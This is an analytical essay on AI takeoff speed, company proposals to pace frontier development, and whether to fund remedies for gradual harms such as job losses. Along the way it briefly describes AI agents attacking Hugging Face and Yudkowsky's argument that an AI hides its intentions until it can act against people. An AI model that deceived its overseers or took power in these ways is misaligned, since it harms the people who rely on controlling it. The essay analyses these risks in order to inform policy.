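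Attention to AI seems to depend on events. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, describes a sudden surge of outrage among the public and in Congress in September 2026, after an Anthropic employee resigned and warned of possible doom. We can only guess whether attention would fade as quickly in a plateau. A plateau would also give safety researchers as much time as a pause of equal length, if their funding continued.

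### From pausing to pacing

In 2026 the leaders of several AI companies began to call for slower development. They mostly asked for pacing, which means slowing down without stopping.

In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that AI may soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. The statement asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, because those tools don't yet exist and no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't ask for an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Ilya Sutskever of the company Safe Superintelligence also signed, and added that pacing works only if countries do it together and that doing it badly could make things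 worse.

According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, in August OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller ones. Its main reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, OpenAI said that more capable models are also riskier to develop and test inside the company. Delaying a release wouldn't have dealt with that risk.

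In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: the attack on Hugging Face and the speed at which AI now helps to build its successors. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek agreements with authoritarian governments. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, he wanted to use the time gained for work on alignment, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), testing and company operations.

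Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Two days later, according to Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026), he said that pacing does not mean stopping. Progress would stay fast, he said, but should be slower than it could be because safety checks and monitoring take time and money. That same month, OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company later cited the competitive disadvantage of this pause as a reason for common standards.

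Anthropic announced on November 30 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. It moved the start of pre-training, the first and largest stage, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

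At 15-fold a year, six weeks of ordinary progress is a gain of about 1.4-fold, so the delay creates almost no overhang. According to WPXI, Amodei called the delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China. The delay would therefore give society little extra time to adapt, but it would be a fairly large competitive sacrifice if nobody else slowed down too.

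### Waiting periods as a speed limit

Anthropic also adopted a rule aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after training a new frontier model, it won't use that model to make future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require all frontier companies to wait 60 to 90 days.

Suppose an AI company builds each new model with the help of the last one, and can't start on the next until the wait is over. The wait then limits the number of new models it can build in a year:

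| Time needed to build a model | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 1 day | 365 | 24 | 6.0 | 4.0 |

A 14-day wait barely slows a company that needs six months to build a model. If AI ever cut that time to a day, the same wait would stretch each model from one day to 15. A waiting period therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is what someone worried about speed would want. But the company could still produce 24 new models a year, which could be far too many for people to check. This may be why Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait.

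A real waiting period would slow development less than the table implies, because the company's researchers and older models could keep working on the next model during the wait. The rule also limits how often models improve but not how much they improve each time, so a very large improvement would still arrive all at once.

On the day Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI proposed limiting how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, instead of how fast AI improves. The proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, was signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people become more capable. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one of the common yardsticks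 for capability.

A ceiling of this kind addresses the objection that speed hardly matters if the end state is the danger, but it can create its own overhang. If regulators removed the ceiling after two years of improvement in chips and methods, companies could use the whole 225-fold gain at once. Raising the ceiling gradually would avoid that. Amodei's legislative proposals combine both ideas, since they would also block models above certain capability levels until safety and security had improved to match.

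### Objections to pacing

Some critics accuse Anthropic of self-interest. According to Berkowitz, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said Amodei's September essay made the case for ending open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. In October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, had already accused the company of using fear to get rules that favoured it. Albergotti (2025) reports Sacks's charge in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* but judges that Anthropic's leaders mean what they say.

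The critics can point to the timing of Anthropic's actions. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that Anthropic first suggested the world might benefit from a slowdown days after it filed confidentially to go public in June 2026. Anthropic made its support conditional on other companies agreeing and on a way to enforce the deal. Tech Trenches adds that Anthropic released a new model ten days after Amodei's September essay, and more models ten days before its shares began trading. Small companies would also find it harder than Anthropic to afford testing, evaluators and a 60-to-90-day wait.

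A rule can benefit Anthropic and still make people safer, just as safety inspections can protect passengers while favoring a large airline over a small rival that can barely afford them. Motives are also hard to prove, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone can check that the company keeps its promises.

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic can currently verify the delay. No outsider saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and the company decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capabilities research. However, the company mentioned a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale in October. Because a false statement there could bring legal trouble, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something.

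Outside evaluators could check such promises, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give some of them access. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls that an excellent commitment but says the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised. Amodei also says nobody should rely on self-regulation by technology companies alone, and gives this as a reason to pass a law. Until one passes, the waiting period depends on the company that adopted it choosing to keep to it.

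Other critics think pacing is far too little. PauseAI wants a full stop, and the AI safety commentator Rob Miles has said it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology's benefits are great, and developers can, in Amodei's view, make it safe. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

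Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country and company joined it. If so, Amodei's objection to a pause is about rivals, and a treaty with inspections could in principle meet it. If not, the objection depends on whether developers can make AI safe. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes they can, or how Anthropic would notice if this belief was wrong.

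Governments have mostly worried about falling behind. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected the September proposal, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". China replied that the call for a slowdown came from a "Cold War playbook", and the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei says, partly because catching up with the leading models is easier than pushing beyond them. On that view, the United States could be much more careful than it is without falling behind.

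Both governments have since taken small steps, but these don't limit how fast anyone trains a model. Amodei's November essay notes that a White House agreement with the AI companies recommends outside evaluators, and that Washington has arranged a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

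## Whether a fast takeoff makes gradual harms not worth preventing

If nothing slows AI companies down, takeoff could come soon and last only months. Some people conclude that it isn't worth working on the harms AI does gradually, such as job losses, deception and the loss of skills.

### The argument in full

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend at the end of 2026. It could retrain clerical workers, teach people to recognise AI-generated scams, or pay for research on keeping very capable AI under control.

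If takeoff is fast, few clerks will lose their jobs before it starts, and most people will still know how to do their work. The takeoff will then make the gradual harms unimportant. If people lose control of AI, they will have much worse problems than unemployment. If they keep control, AI could produce enough for everyone, block scams and teach people any skill they want to relearn.

If takeoff is slow, gradual harms are a large part of the problem, but governments, employers and schools have years to respond, so the foundation's money matters less. On this argument, the foundation should fund the control research whether takeoff is fast or slow.

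The argument against preventing gradual harms requires a takeoff that is fast and starts soon. A three-month takeoff that starts in 2045 leaves 18 years for job losses to build up, and a ten-year takeoff that starts in 2028 leaves more than a decade. The argument also assumes that takeoff ends the gradual harms, and that money spent on preventing them would otherwise go to something more important.

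### Whether the economy would change first

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagree about how much AI will change the world before it becomes extremely powerful. Christiano argues that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that transforms the economy. He reasons that companies are trying to make AI useful, and that technologies usually improve steadily at whatever their makers focus on.

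Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress, because chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have never built anything like a power station. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to build such things, so the leap from chimpanzees to humans is weak evidence about a technology that people are deliberately making more useful.

Yudkowsky thinks the leap shows that a small change in design can enormously change what a mind can do. He also doubts that slightly weaker AI would transform the economy, because other things would limit its effect. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves almost no time if testing and approval take months. An AI also has a reason to behave well while it can hide only 95 percent of its intentions, and can act once it can hide all of them. Yudkowsky therefore expects economic growth to stay fairly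 normal until AI suddenly kills everyone.

If Yudkowsky is right, mass unemployment may never arrive, because the world will end first. Christiano expects years of upheaval before the most powerful systems exist, with gradual harms a large part of it. AI's wide use today fits Christiano's picture better, but it doesn't settle the dispute. Yudkowsky never denied that weaker systems would come first, and world output hasn't come close to the four-year doubling that Christiano expects.

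### AI that speeds up AI research

The most likely cause of a fast takeoff is a loop in which AI improves the software that makes AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives a roughly even chance that such a loop would make progress accelerate. Progress accelerates only if each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner, even as the easy discoveries run out.

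Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI, and each doubling lets the AI do twice as much research in the same time. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third just under 7. If this pattern continued, all later doublings would happen within four years of the start, though physical limits would stop the process before then. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress keeps slowing.

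The most detailed outside attempt to measure this loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate is that the pace of improvement roughly doubled in a year. According to the report, much of which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a combined score on many tests had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but said its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more data.

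The estimate warrants caution. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned the speed-up might not extend beyond tasks that a computer can grade to messier work. Anthropic also removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers.

Employees' own estimates are much higher. Those who used Anthropic's best internal model said AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR got that figure from informal polls and interviews. It is hard to reconcile with progress that is only twice as fast, unless employees overestimate how much AI helps them or something else slows research.

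Computing power for experiments is one thing that could hold it back. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI multiplies research labour by ten and compute stays the same, progress is only 3.5 times as fast (10^0.55). A twelvefold increase in labour would make it 3.9 times as fast. Doubling the pace through labour alone would require about 3.5 times as much labour.

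Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have bought more compute for experiments as its researchers became more productive. With that included, AI's share of the speed-up falls from METR's 80 percent to less than half. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, since a company can run many more experiments without speeding up the growth of its largest training runs. If Tadepalli is right, a limit on research compute would slow the loop considerably.

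Some of the acceleration may also have come from a single advance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Such an advance can speed up progress for a year or two without starting a feedback loop.

A single doubling of the pace of progress is not a fast takeoff. Suppose the world is ten years from a complete transformation at the old pace. If progress stays twice as fast, the transformation takes five years. If the pace keeps doubling, so that companies make two years of progress in the first year, four in the second and then eight a year, the transformation takes two and a half years. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive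 extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's data show that progress sped up, but we can't infer from one doubling whether it will keep speeding up.

### Current forecasts

Forecasters still disagree by more than a decade. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

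Opinions about AI also change quickly. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* says that the programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025 and changed his mind two months later. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15 to 30 percent this year. A government that started and cancelled retraining schemes each time opinion changed would never finish one.

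### How many years of harm a remedy prevents

A simple model shows how much these forecasts matter. Suppose a harm does the same damage every year until a transformation ends it, either by solving it or by causing something far worse. The transformation has the same chance, q, of happening each year. A remedy takes n years to set up and then prevents the harm completely.

The remedy is useful only if the transformation hasn't happened after n years, which has a probability of (1 − q)ⁿ. It then prevents one year of harm, and another if the transformation holds off for one more year, and so on. Adding up those chances gives

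years of harm prevented = (1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − q)ⁿ⁺¹ + … = (1 − q)ⁿ / q

Take q = 10 percent as the slow case and q = 50 percent as the fast one:

| Years to set up the remedy | Slow case | Fast case | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 8.1 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 0.06 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.002 | 1.7 |

Someone who thinks the two cases equally likely should expect a two-year remedy to prevent 4.3 years of harm, and 94 percent of that comes from the slow case. Averaging the two yearly chances first, to 30 percent, would wrongly give only 1.6 years, because the average leaves out the possibility that the harm lasts a very long time.

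Now suppose the remedy costs as much as one year of the harm, so it is worthwhile if it prevents more than a year. Someone would have to be at least 93 percent sure of the fast case to reject it. Even if the remedy were useless in the fast case, a 13 percent chance of the slow one would justify it.

The argument from fast takeoff therefore holds only if takeoff is nearly certain to end the harm soon, and the forecasts don't provide that certainty. If full automation ended the harm, Erdil's median of 2040 would imply about a 5 percent chance each year of the harm ending, and a remedy that takes two years to work would prevent 18 years of harm on average. If Legg's minimal AGI ended it instead, the yearly chance would be around 60 percent, and the same remedy would prevent about three months of harm.

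But minimal AGI, Legg's term for AI that can do the kinds of mental work ordinary people typically can, wouldn't end job losses. Employers would probably replace more people once they had it. The harm would end only if people then shared the gains, or if something much worse happened. So the right q for job losses may be much lower than the yearly chance of AGI. For scams, q could be higher if better AI soon lets banks and phone companies block them.

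The table also gives a reason to prefer quick remedies. A law requiring employers to give six months' notice of automation could be in force within a year, while rebuilding a country's vocational colleges might take ten years. In the slow case, the law prevents less than three times as many years of harm as rebuilding the colleges does, but in the fast case it prevents about 500 times as many.

### If other people would act anyway

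The model overstates the benefit of early work in the slow case because it leaves out the possibility that someone else would introduce the remedy. If a government would have introduced the same two-year remedy on its own five years later, the foundation's early work prevents only the harm in those five years. That lowers the benefit from 8.1 years to 3.3 in the slow case and hardly changes it in the fast one. The average falls from 4.3 years to 1.9, which is still more than a year.

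Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about safety work in a 2022 post, *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work on AI x-risk*. He argued that in a slow takeoff, companies will encounter many AI control problems while their systems are still weak, and will pay people to fix them. People who start early should therefore look for problems that companies won't fix on their own. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so most of the useful research will come from people who are already worried.

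The same advice applies to gradual harms. An airline has good reason to keep its pilots able to fly without the autopilot, since a crash would be very expensive. An accountancy firm has less reason to train juniors it may not need for five years, especially if they could leave for a competitor. The foundation could do more good by funding the juniors' training than the pilots'.

Yudkowsky doubts that having more time makes governments respond at all. He pointed out in 2021 that during the Covid-19 pandemic, governments let drug regulators keep to their leisurely pace, and rich countries didn't rush to build more vaccine factories once they had most of the doses they needed. His criticism is too harsh on governments that paid for vaccines before anyone knew they would work, but it is a fair warning against assuming that governments will deal with the harms of a slow takeoff just because they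 have time.

### Harms that outlast the takeoff

The model also assumes that the harm stops when the transformation comes. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the harm becomes entrenched and lasts another 100 years unless a remedy is ready in time. The remedy's expected benefit then grows by five years (5 percent of 100) multiplied by the chance that it is ready. The benefit rises from 8.1 years to 12.15 in the slow case and more than triples, from 0.5 years to 1.75, in the fast case.

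Job losses could become entrenched in this way if they cost people political influence. Someone who still has a wage and a union when takeoff begins can bargain for a share of what AI produces, but someone who lost both five years earlier may get only what the owners of AI choose to give, a risk described in the theory of gradual disempowerment. Retraining does little to reduce this dependence, whereas a legal right to a share of the income from AI might reduce it a lot.

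MacAskill and Moorhouse give a more extreme case, in which a politician or company leader uses AI of middling ability to seize control of a country before anyone builds superintelligence. It would then be too late to ask a more capable AI to restore the balance of power, because whoever had seized power would control that AI too.

### Harms that weaken the response to a takeoff

A fast takeoff would give officials very little time to make important decisions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

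Deception and lost skills would make such decisions even harder. A minister might have an hour to decide whether to shut down a group of data centres. If half the warnings reaching the office are fake and the staff have relied on AI summaries for years, the minister can do much less with that hour. The gradual harms might then do most of their damage during a fast takeoff, the case where the original argument ignores them.

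Some of the people who would have to check AI's work are showing early signs of worry. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and interviewed 53 people. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that many feared losing the deeper skills needed to write and critique code. They also often took questions to Claude instead of colleagues, which left fewer chances for mentoring. These are fears, not measured losses, and the colonoscopy studies described earlier have conflicting results on whether experienced people lose skill.

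Even a tiny effect on the outcome of a takeoff could outweigh everything else in the model. If losing control of AI would be as bad as 10,000 years of the gradual harm, a remedy that cut the chance of that by 0.01 percentage points would be worth as much as preventing another year of the gradual harm, which is twice the remedy's original value in the fast case. But this reasoning can justify almost anything. Nobody knows whether teaching people to recognise scams lowers the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points or not at all, and research aimed directly at the risk probably lowers it by more.

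### Money and attention

The foundation has to choose, because a dollar it spends on retraining can't also pay for control research. If the foundation believes a catastrophe is fairly likely and that researchers can reduce the risk, control research could easily be the better use of its money, even though retraining would do more good than it costs.

A whole society isn't in that position. A labour ministry that cancelled its retraining scheme wouldn't send the money to AI safety researchers, and most of the people who run such schemes couldn't do the research. A few foundations do face this conflict, as do researchers who could work on either problem and politicians with room for only one AI bill.

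People have argued fiercely over that last kind of choice. American AI companies want a federal law that would override the states' AI laws. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* describes a proposal from the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht that AI safety advocates accept such a law in exchange for federal rules on the most advanced models. Leicht expects worries about children and jobs to displace worries about those models as AI becomes a bigger political issue, so he thinks the advocates should make a deal while they still can.

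Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, agrees that the other worries will probably get more attention but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that safety advocates will need allies if they are outnumbered, and that people campaigning about children and jobs won't help a group that has already abandoned them. He also thinks the deal couldn't pass, because Democrats would demand exceptions that would lose Republican votes.

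Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with 10,800 people for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Reading about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about those risks without making them less concerned about present harms. The experiments didn't test whether reading about job losses makes people care less about catastrophe, and a legislature has less time to deal with several problems than a person has capacity to worry about them. Still, the results don't support the idea that the public can take only one AI problem seriously.

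### Which problems can wait for better AI

The claim that AI will solve the gradual harms is sometimes right. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if AI will soon make drug discovery vastly faster, searching for new drugs by hand now mostly helps patients in the few years before that happens. They also see limited value in preparing today for nanotechnology, which will probably arrive late in the takeoff.

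Other problems come too early to leave to later AI. AI systems may be able to mislead the public before any can protect people from being misled. People also have limited time to set precedents. Governments are writing the rules for autonomous weapons now, and those rules could influence how many armed drones countries build later.

Some solutions take years no matter how capable the AI is. A country can't hold elections every week, and an official who has never studied AI won't become an expert during a crisis. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want decision-makers to learn the background before they need it. This is a strong reason to protect human skills, mainly those people would use to supervise AI or govern during a takeoff. It is less urgent to protect routine skills, such as a clerk's ability to write a standard letter.

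Agreements to share power or wealth are easiest while nobody knows who will come out ahead. If the United States and China are each unsure of winning a race to superintelligence, each might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of getting all of them, because the first 20 percent is worth far more to a country than the last. Once one country has won, it has little reason to share. The same logic applies to workers and the owners of AI companies. AI could later design a fair system for distributing income, but owners who already knew they had come out ahead would have little reason to agree to it.

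Many of these preparations are slow, which matters most if takeoff is fast. If a transformation has a 50 percent chance of happening each year, a treaty that takes five years to negotiate has only a 3 percent chance of being ready in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument is therefore strongest for preparations that take a year or two, or that would bring enormous benefits if they were ready. Their argument also depends on people keeping control of AI. If Yudkowsky is right that they won't, an agreement about sharing the wealth would be worthless.

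### If AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject fast takeoff in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects on the economy and society to take decades. Researchers have to invent a method, companies turn it into products, and people adopt the products and reorganise their work around them. Each stage can only go so fast, so a laboratory breakthrough doesn't immediately change how an insurance office works.

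If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the yearly chance of a transformation that ends the gradual harms is very low. At 2 percent a year, a remedy that takes two years to take effect would prevent about 48 years of harm on average. They think that AI will bring the usual problems of new technologies under capitalism, such as inequality, and that drastic measures aimed at superintelligence would make those problems worse. For catastrophic risks, they mainly recommend resilience, which means making society better able to withstand shocks and recover from them.

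*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* presents this account of how technology affects society as the core of its thesis, rather than a prediction of any particular effect. That makes the thesis harder to refute with a single piece of news. METR's estimate, for example, is about how fast one company's models improve. Employers could still take decades to reorganise, and total employment at the American firms in the payroll data described earlier was still growing in June 2026.

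The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. Unlike electricity, a sufficiently capable AI system might plan how to reorganise a factory around itself, write the software and train the staff. Regulators and customers could still slow its adoption, as they can with any new product.

*AI is not normal technology* objects instead that the effects of AI could arrive gradually, at least at first, and still be unlike those of any earlier technology. If machines eventually did all human work, wages would collapse even after a slow transition, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulations. This objection therefore makes the gradual harms more important.

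Slow adoption also gives less protection against loss of control than against job losses. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in a test, and no customer had to adopt them first. So someone can accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about offices and factories and still worry about what happens inside AI companies.

### Preparing for one speed while hoping for another

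People can plan for more than one takeoff speed. In 2014 Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that people should try to make takeoff slower but aim early safety research at a fast one. In a slow takeoff, researchers would know much better what kind of AI they were dealing with, and widespread public concern might lead to funding for hundreds of times as much safety work as had been done before. An extra researcher today therefore makes the most difference if takeoff is fast and that knowledge and funding never come.

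Suppose 100 people will work on safety before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before a slow one, and that an additional researcher's value is the percentage they add to that total. One more researcher adds 1 percent in the fast case and 0.01 percent in the slow case. Even someone who thinks a slow takeoff is 90 percent likely should then prepare for the fast one, because a 10 percent chance of adding 1 percent is worth about eleven times as much as a 90 percent chance of adding 0.01 percent.

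Work on gradual harms, by contrast, is usually more useful if takeoff is slow. Most retraining schemes can't help in a fast takeoff, because the clerks have no time to benefit, while a safety researcher can still do something useful. So it is consistent for a safety researcher to plan for a fast takeoff and for a labour ministry to plan for a slow one, even if they agree on the odds. Cotton-Barratt and Ord also warn against assuming a fast takeoff when choosing an overall strategy, since the strategy can affect how fast takeoff is. A government that gave up on gradual harms because it expected a fast takeoff might also give up on slowing the takeoff.

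In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that many at the company considered an early but slow takeoff the safest. An early start would leave less of an overhang, and a slow takeoff would give people time to adapt.

OpenAI had an obvious interest in a conclusion that favoured building AGI soon. And as the previous section explained, early progress in AI can speed up later progress, so an early start doesn't guarantee a slow takeoff.

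An early but slow takeoff is also when gradual harms are most urgent. If AI matches people at most work in 2028 but does not far surpass them until 2038, workers face a decade of job losses starting in about two years. A remedy that took two years to set up would be ready just in time if governments began now, but if they began in 2032, it would miss the first six years of losses.

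## How to prepare for stops and for fast change

A government can prepare now by reducing how much people stand to lose, slowing the change, giving people longer to absorb it, or helping them recover faster. For example, requiring hospitals to keep a second AI supplier reduces what they lose if one fails, while a notice period gives them longer to absorb the loss.

The table rates the main measures against the three kinds of stop and a fast takeoff. The ratings are rough judgements that assume each measure is already in place when trouble starts.

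| Measure | Main effect | Investment stops | AI in use stops | Development halts | Fast takeoff | Cases helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on borrowing | Less to lose | Yes | No | Yes | No | 2 |
| Stress tests | Less to lose | Yes | Some | Yes | No | 3 |
| Second AI supplier | Less to lose | Yes | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Temporary tax on adoption | Slower change | No | Some | No | No | 1 |
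| Limits on the pace of development | Slower change | No | No | Some | Yes | 2 |
| Automatic income support | More time | Yes | Some | Some | Some | 4 |
| Notice before withdrawal | More time | Some | Yes | No | No | 2 |
| Lifting a pause in steps | More time | No | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| Wage insurance | Faster recovery | Yes | Some | No | No | 2 |
| Staff who keep practising | Faster recovery | Some | Yes | No | Some | 3 |
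| Drills without AI | Faster recovery | Some | Yes | No | Some | 3 |

Income support helps at least a little in every case, because it replaces lost income whatever caused the loss. Limits on borrowing help in a halt as well as a bust, since companies have borrowed expecting to sell better models and would still owe the money if governments banned training them. The adoption tax looks weak in the table only because the table leaves out gradual job losses, which the tax is mainly meant to address.

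### Income support that starts automatically

In most American states, unemployment benefits last 26 weeks. The Extended Benefits programme adds 13 or 20 weeks when a state's unemployment rate passes a set level, but it rarely starts, according to *Should We Have Automatic Triggers for Unemployment Benefit Duration* (Chodorow-Reich, Ganong and Gruber). In 2008 national unemployment didn't reach 6.5 percent, one of the thresholds, until ten months into the recession. Congress has had to pass temporary extensions in every recession for 40 years.

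A trigger can respond to a rise in unemployment instead of its level. Under a rule devised by the economist Claudia Sahm, payments would start when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is half a percentage point above its lowest value in the previous 12 months.

American unemployment was 4.2 percent in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). If a bust pushed it up by half a point a month, Sahm's rule would start payments in the second month and the 6.5 percent threshold would start them in the fifth. If AI instead raised unemployment by 0.3 points a year, Sahm's rule would never start payments, and unemployment would take almost eight years to reach the threshold. A government that wants to cover both sudden and gradual job losses therefore needs both triggers.

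The unemployment rate that triggers longer benefits also has to be low enough for a slow rise to reach it soon. Chodorow-Reich and John Coglianese proposed lengthening benefits to 60 weeks at 9 percent unemployment and 73 weeks at 10 percent, according to the Hamilton Project's summary in *The Problem*. If unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points a year, it would take 16 years to reach 9 percent.

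A trigger that is too sensitive wastes money. When Chodorow-Reich and colleagues applied Sahm's rule to individual states, unemployment often stayed flat or fell in the six months after the trigger fired, partly because early state figures are unreliable. When they used the national figure instead, state unemployment then rose by at least one percentage point in about half of cases and never fell.

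They also simulated 18 automatic designs over the years 2001 to 2015. For the same money, Congress's improvised extensions paid benefits at times when jobs were scarcer than when the automatic designs would have paid them. But the emergency benefits lapsed seven times between 2002 and 2012, and in January 2014 the maximum extension dropped from 67 weeks to zero, a sudden stop for anyone living on the benefits. Equitable Growth's *How to replace COVID relief deadlines with automatic ‘triggers’* recommends "off-triggers", which wind benefits down as the economy recovers instead of ending them on a fixed date.

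There is decent evidence that benefits help. Anthropic's (2026) policy framework on AI and jobs cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic which found that longer benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work and helped families keep up essential spending. NELP's *A Vetted Solution to Potential AI Job Loss* estimates that each dollar of benefits generates nearly two dollars of local economic activity. However, NELP campaigns for workers, and the gain would be smaller when the economy is already busy.

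A trigger doesn't help if the payments arrive late. Anthropic notes that many states still run unemployment insurance on old computer systems, which took months to deliver the emergency extensions during the pandemic. Replacing those systems would help in any recession, whether or not AI caused it.

Limiting payments to people who lost their jobs to AI would be difficult, because it is hard to identify them. The available trackers rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in exposed occupations, according to Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026). A claims office would have to decide whether an insurer dismissed a clerk because of its new software or because of high interest rates, when often both contributed. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favours general unemployment insurance because nobody knows which workers will need it. OpenAI's *20 Ideas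 for AI-Era Industrial Policy* also calls for existing programmes to work at scale, with automatic support defined in advance.

Longer unemployment benefits won't be enough if the jobs don't come back, because they don't train workers for a new occupation. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that unemployment insurance was designed for temporary losses of income, not for the decline of whole occupations.

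### Wage insurance and taxes on adoption

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argues that government can best help workers by buying time, both slowing job losses and supporting incomes. He recommends wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff, and training grants, with long-term income support if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. He would accept some inefficiency because he expects AI's productivity gains to make up for it.

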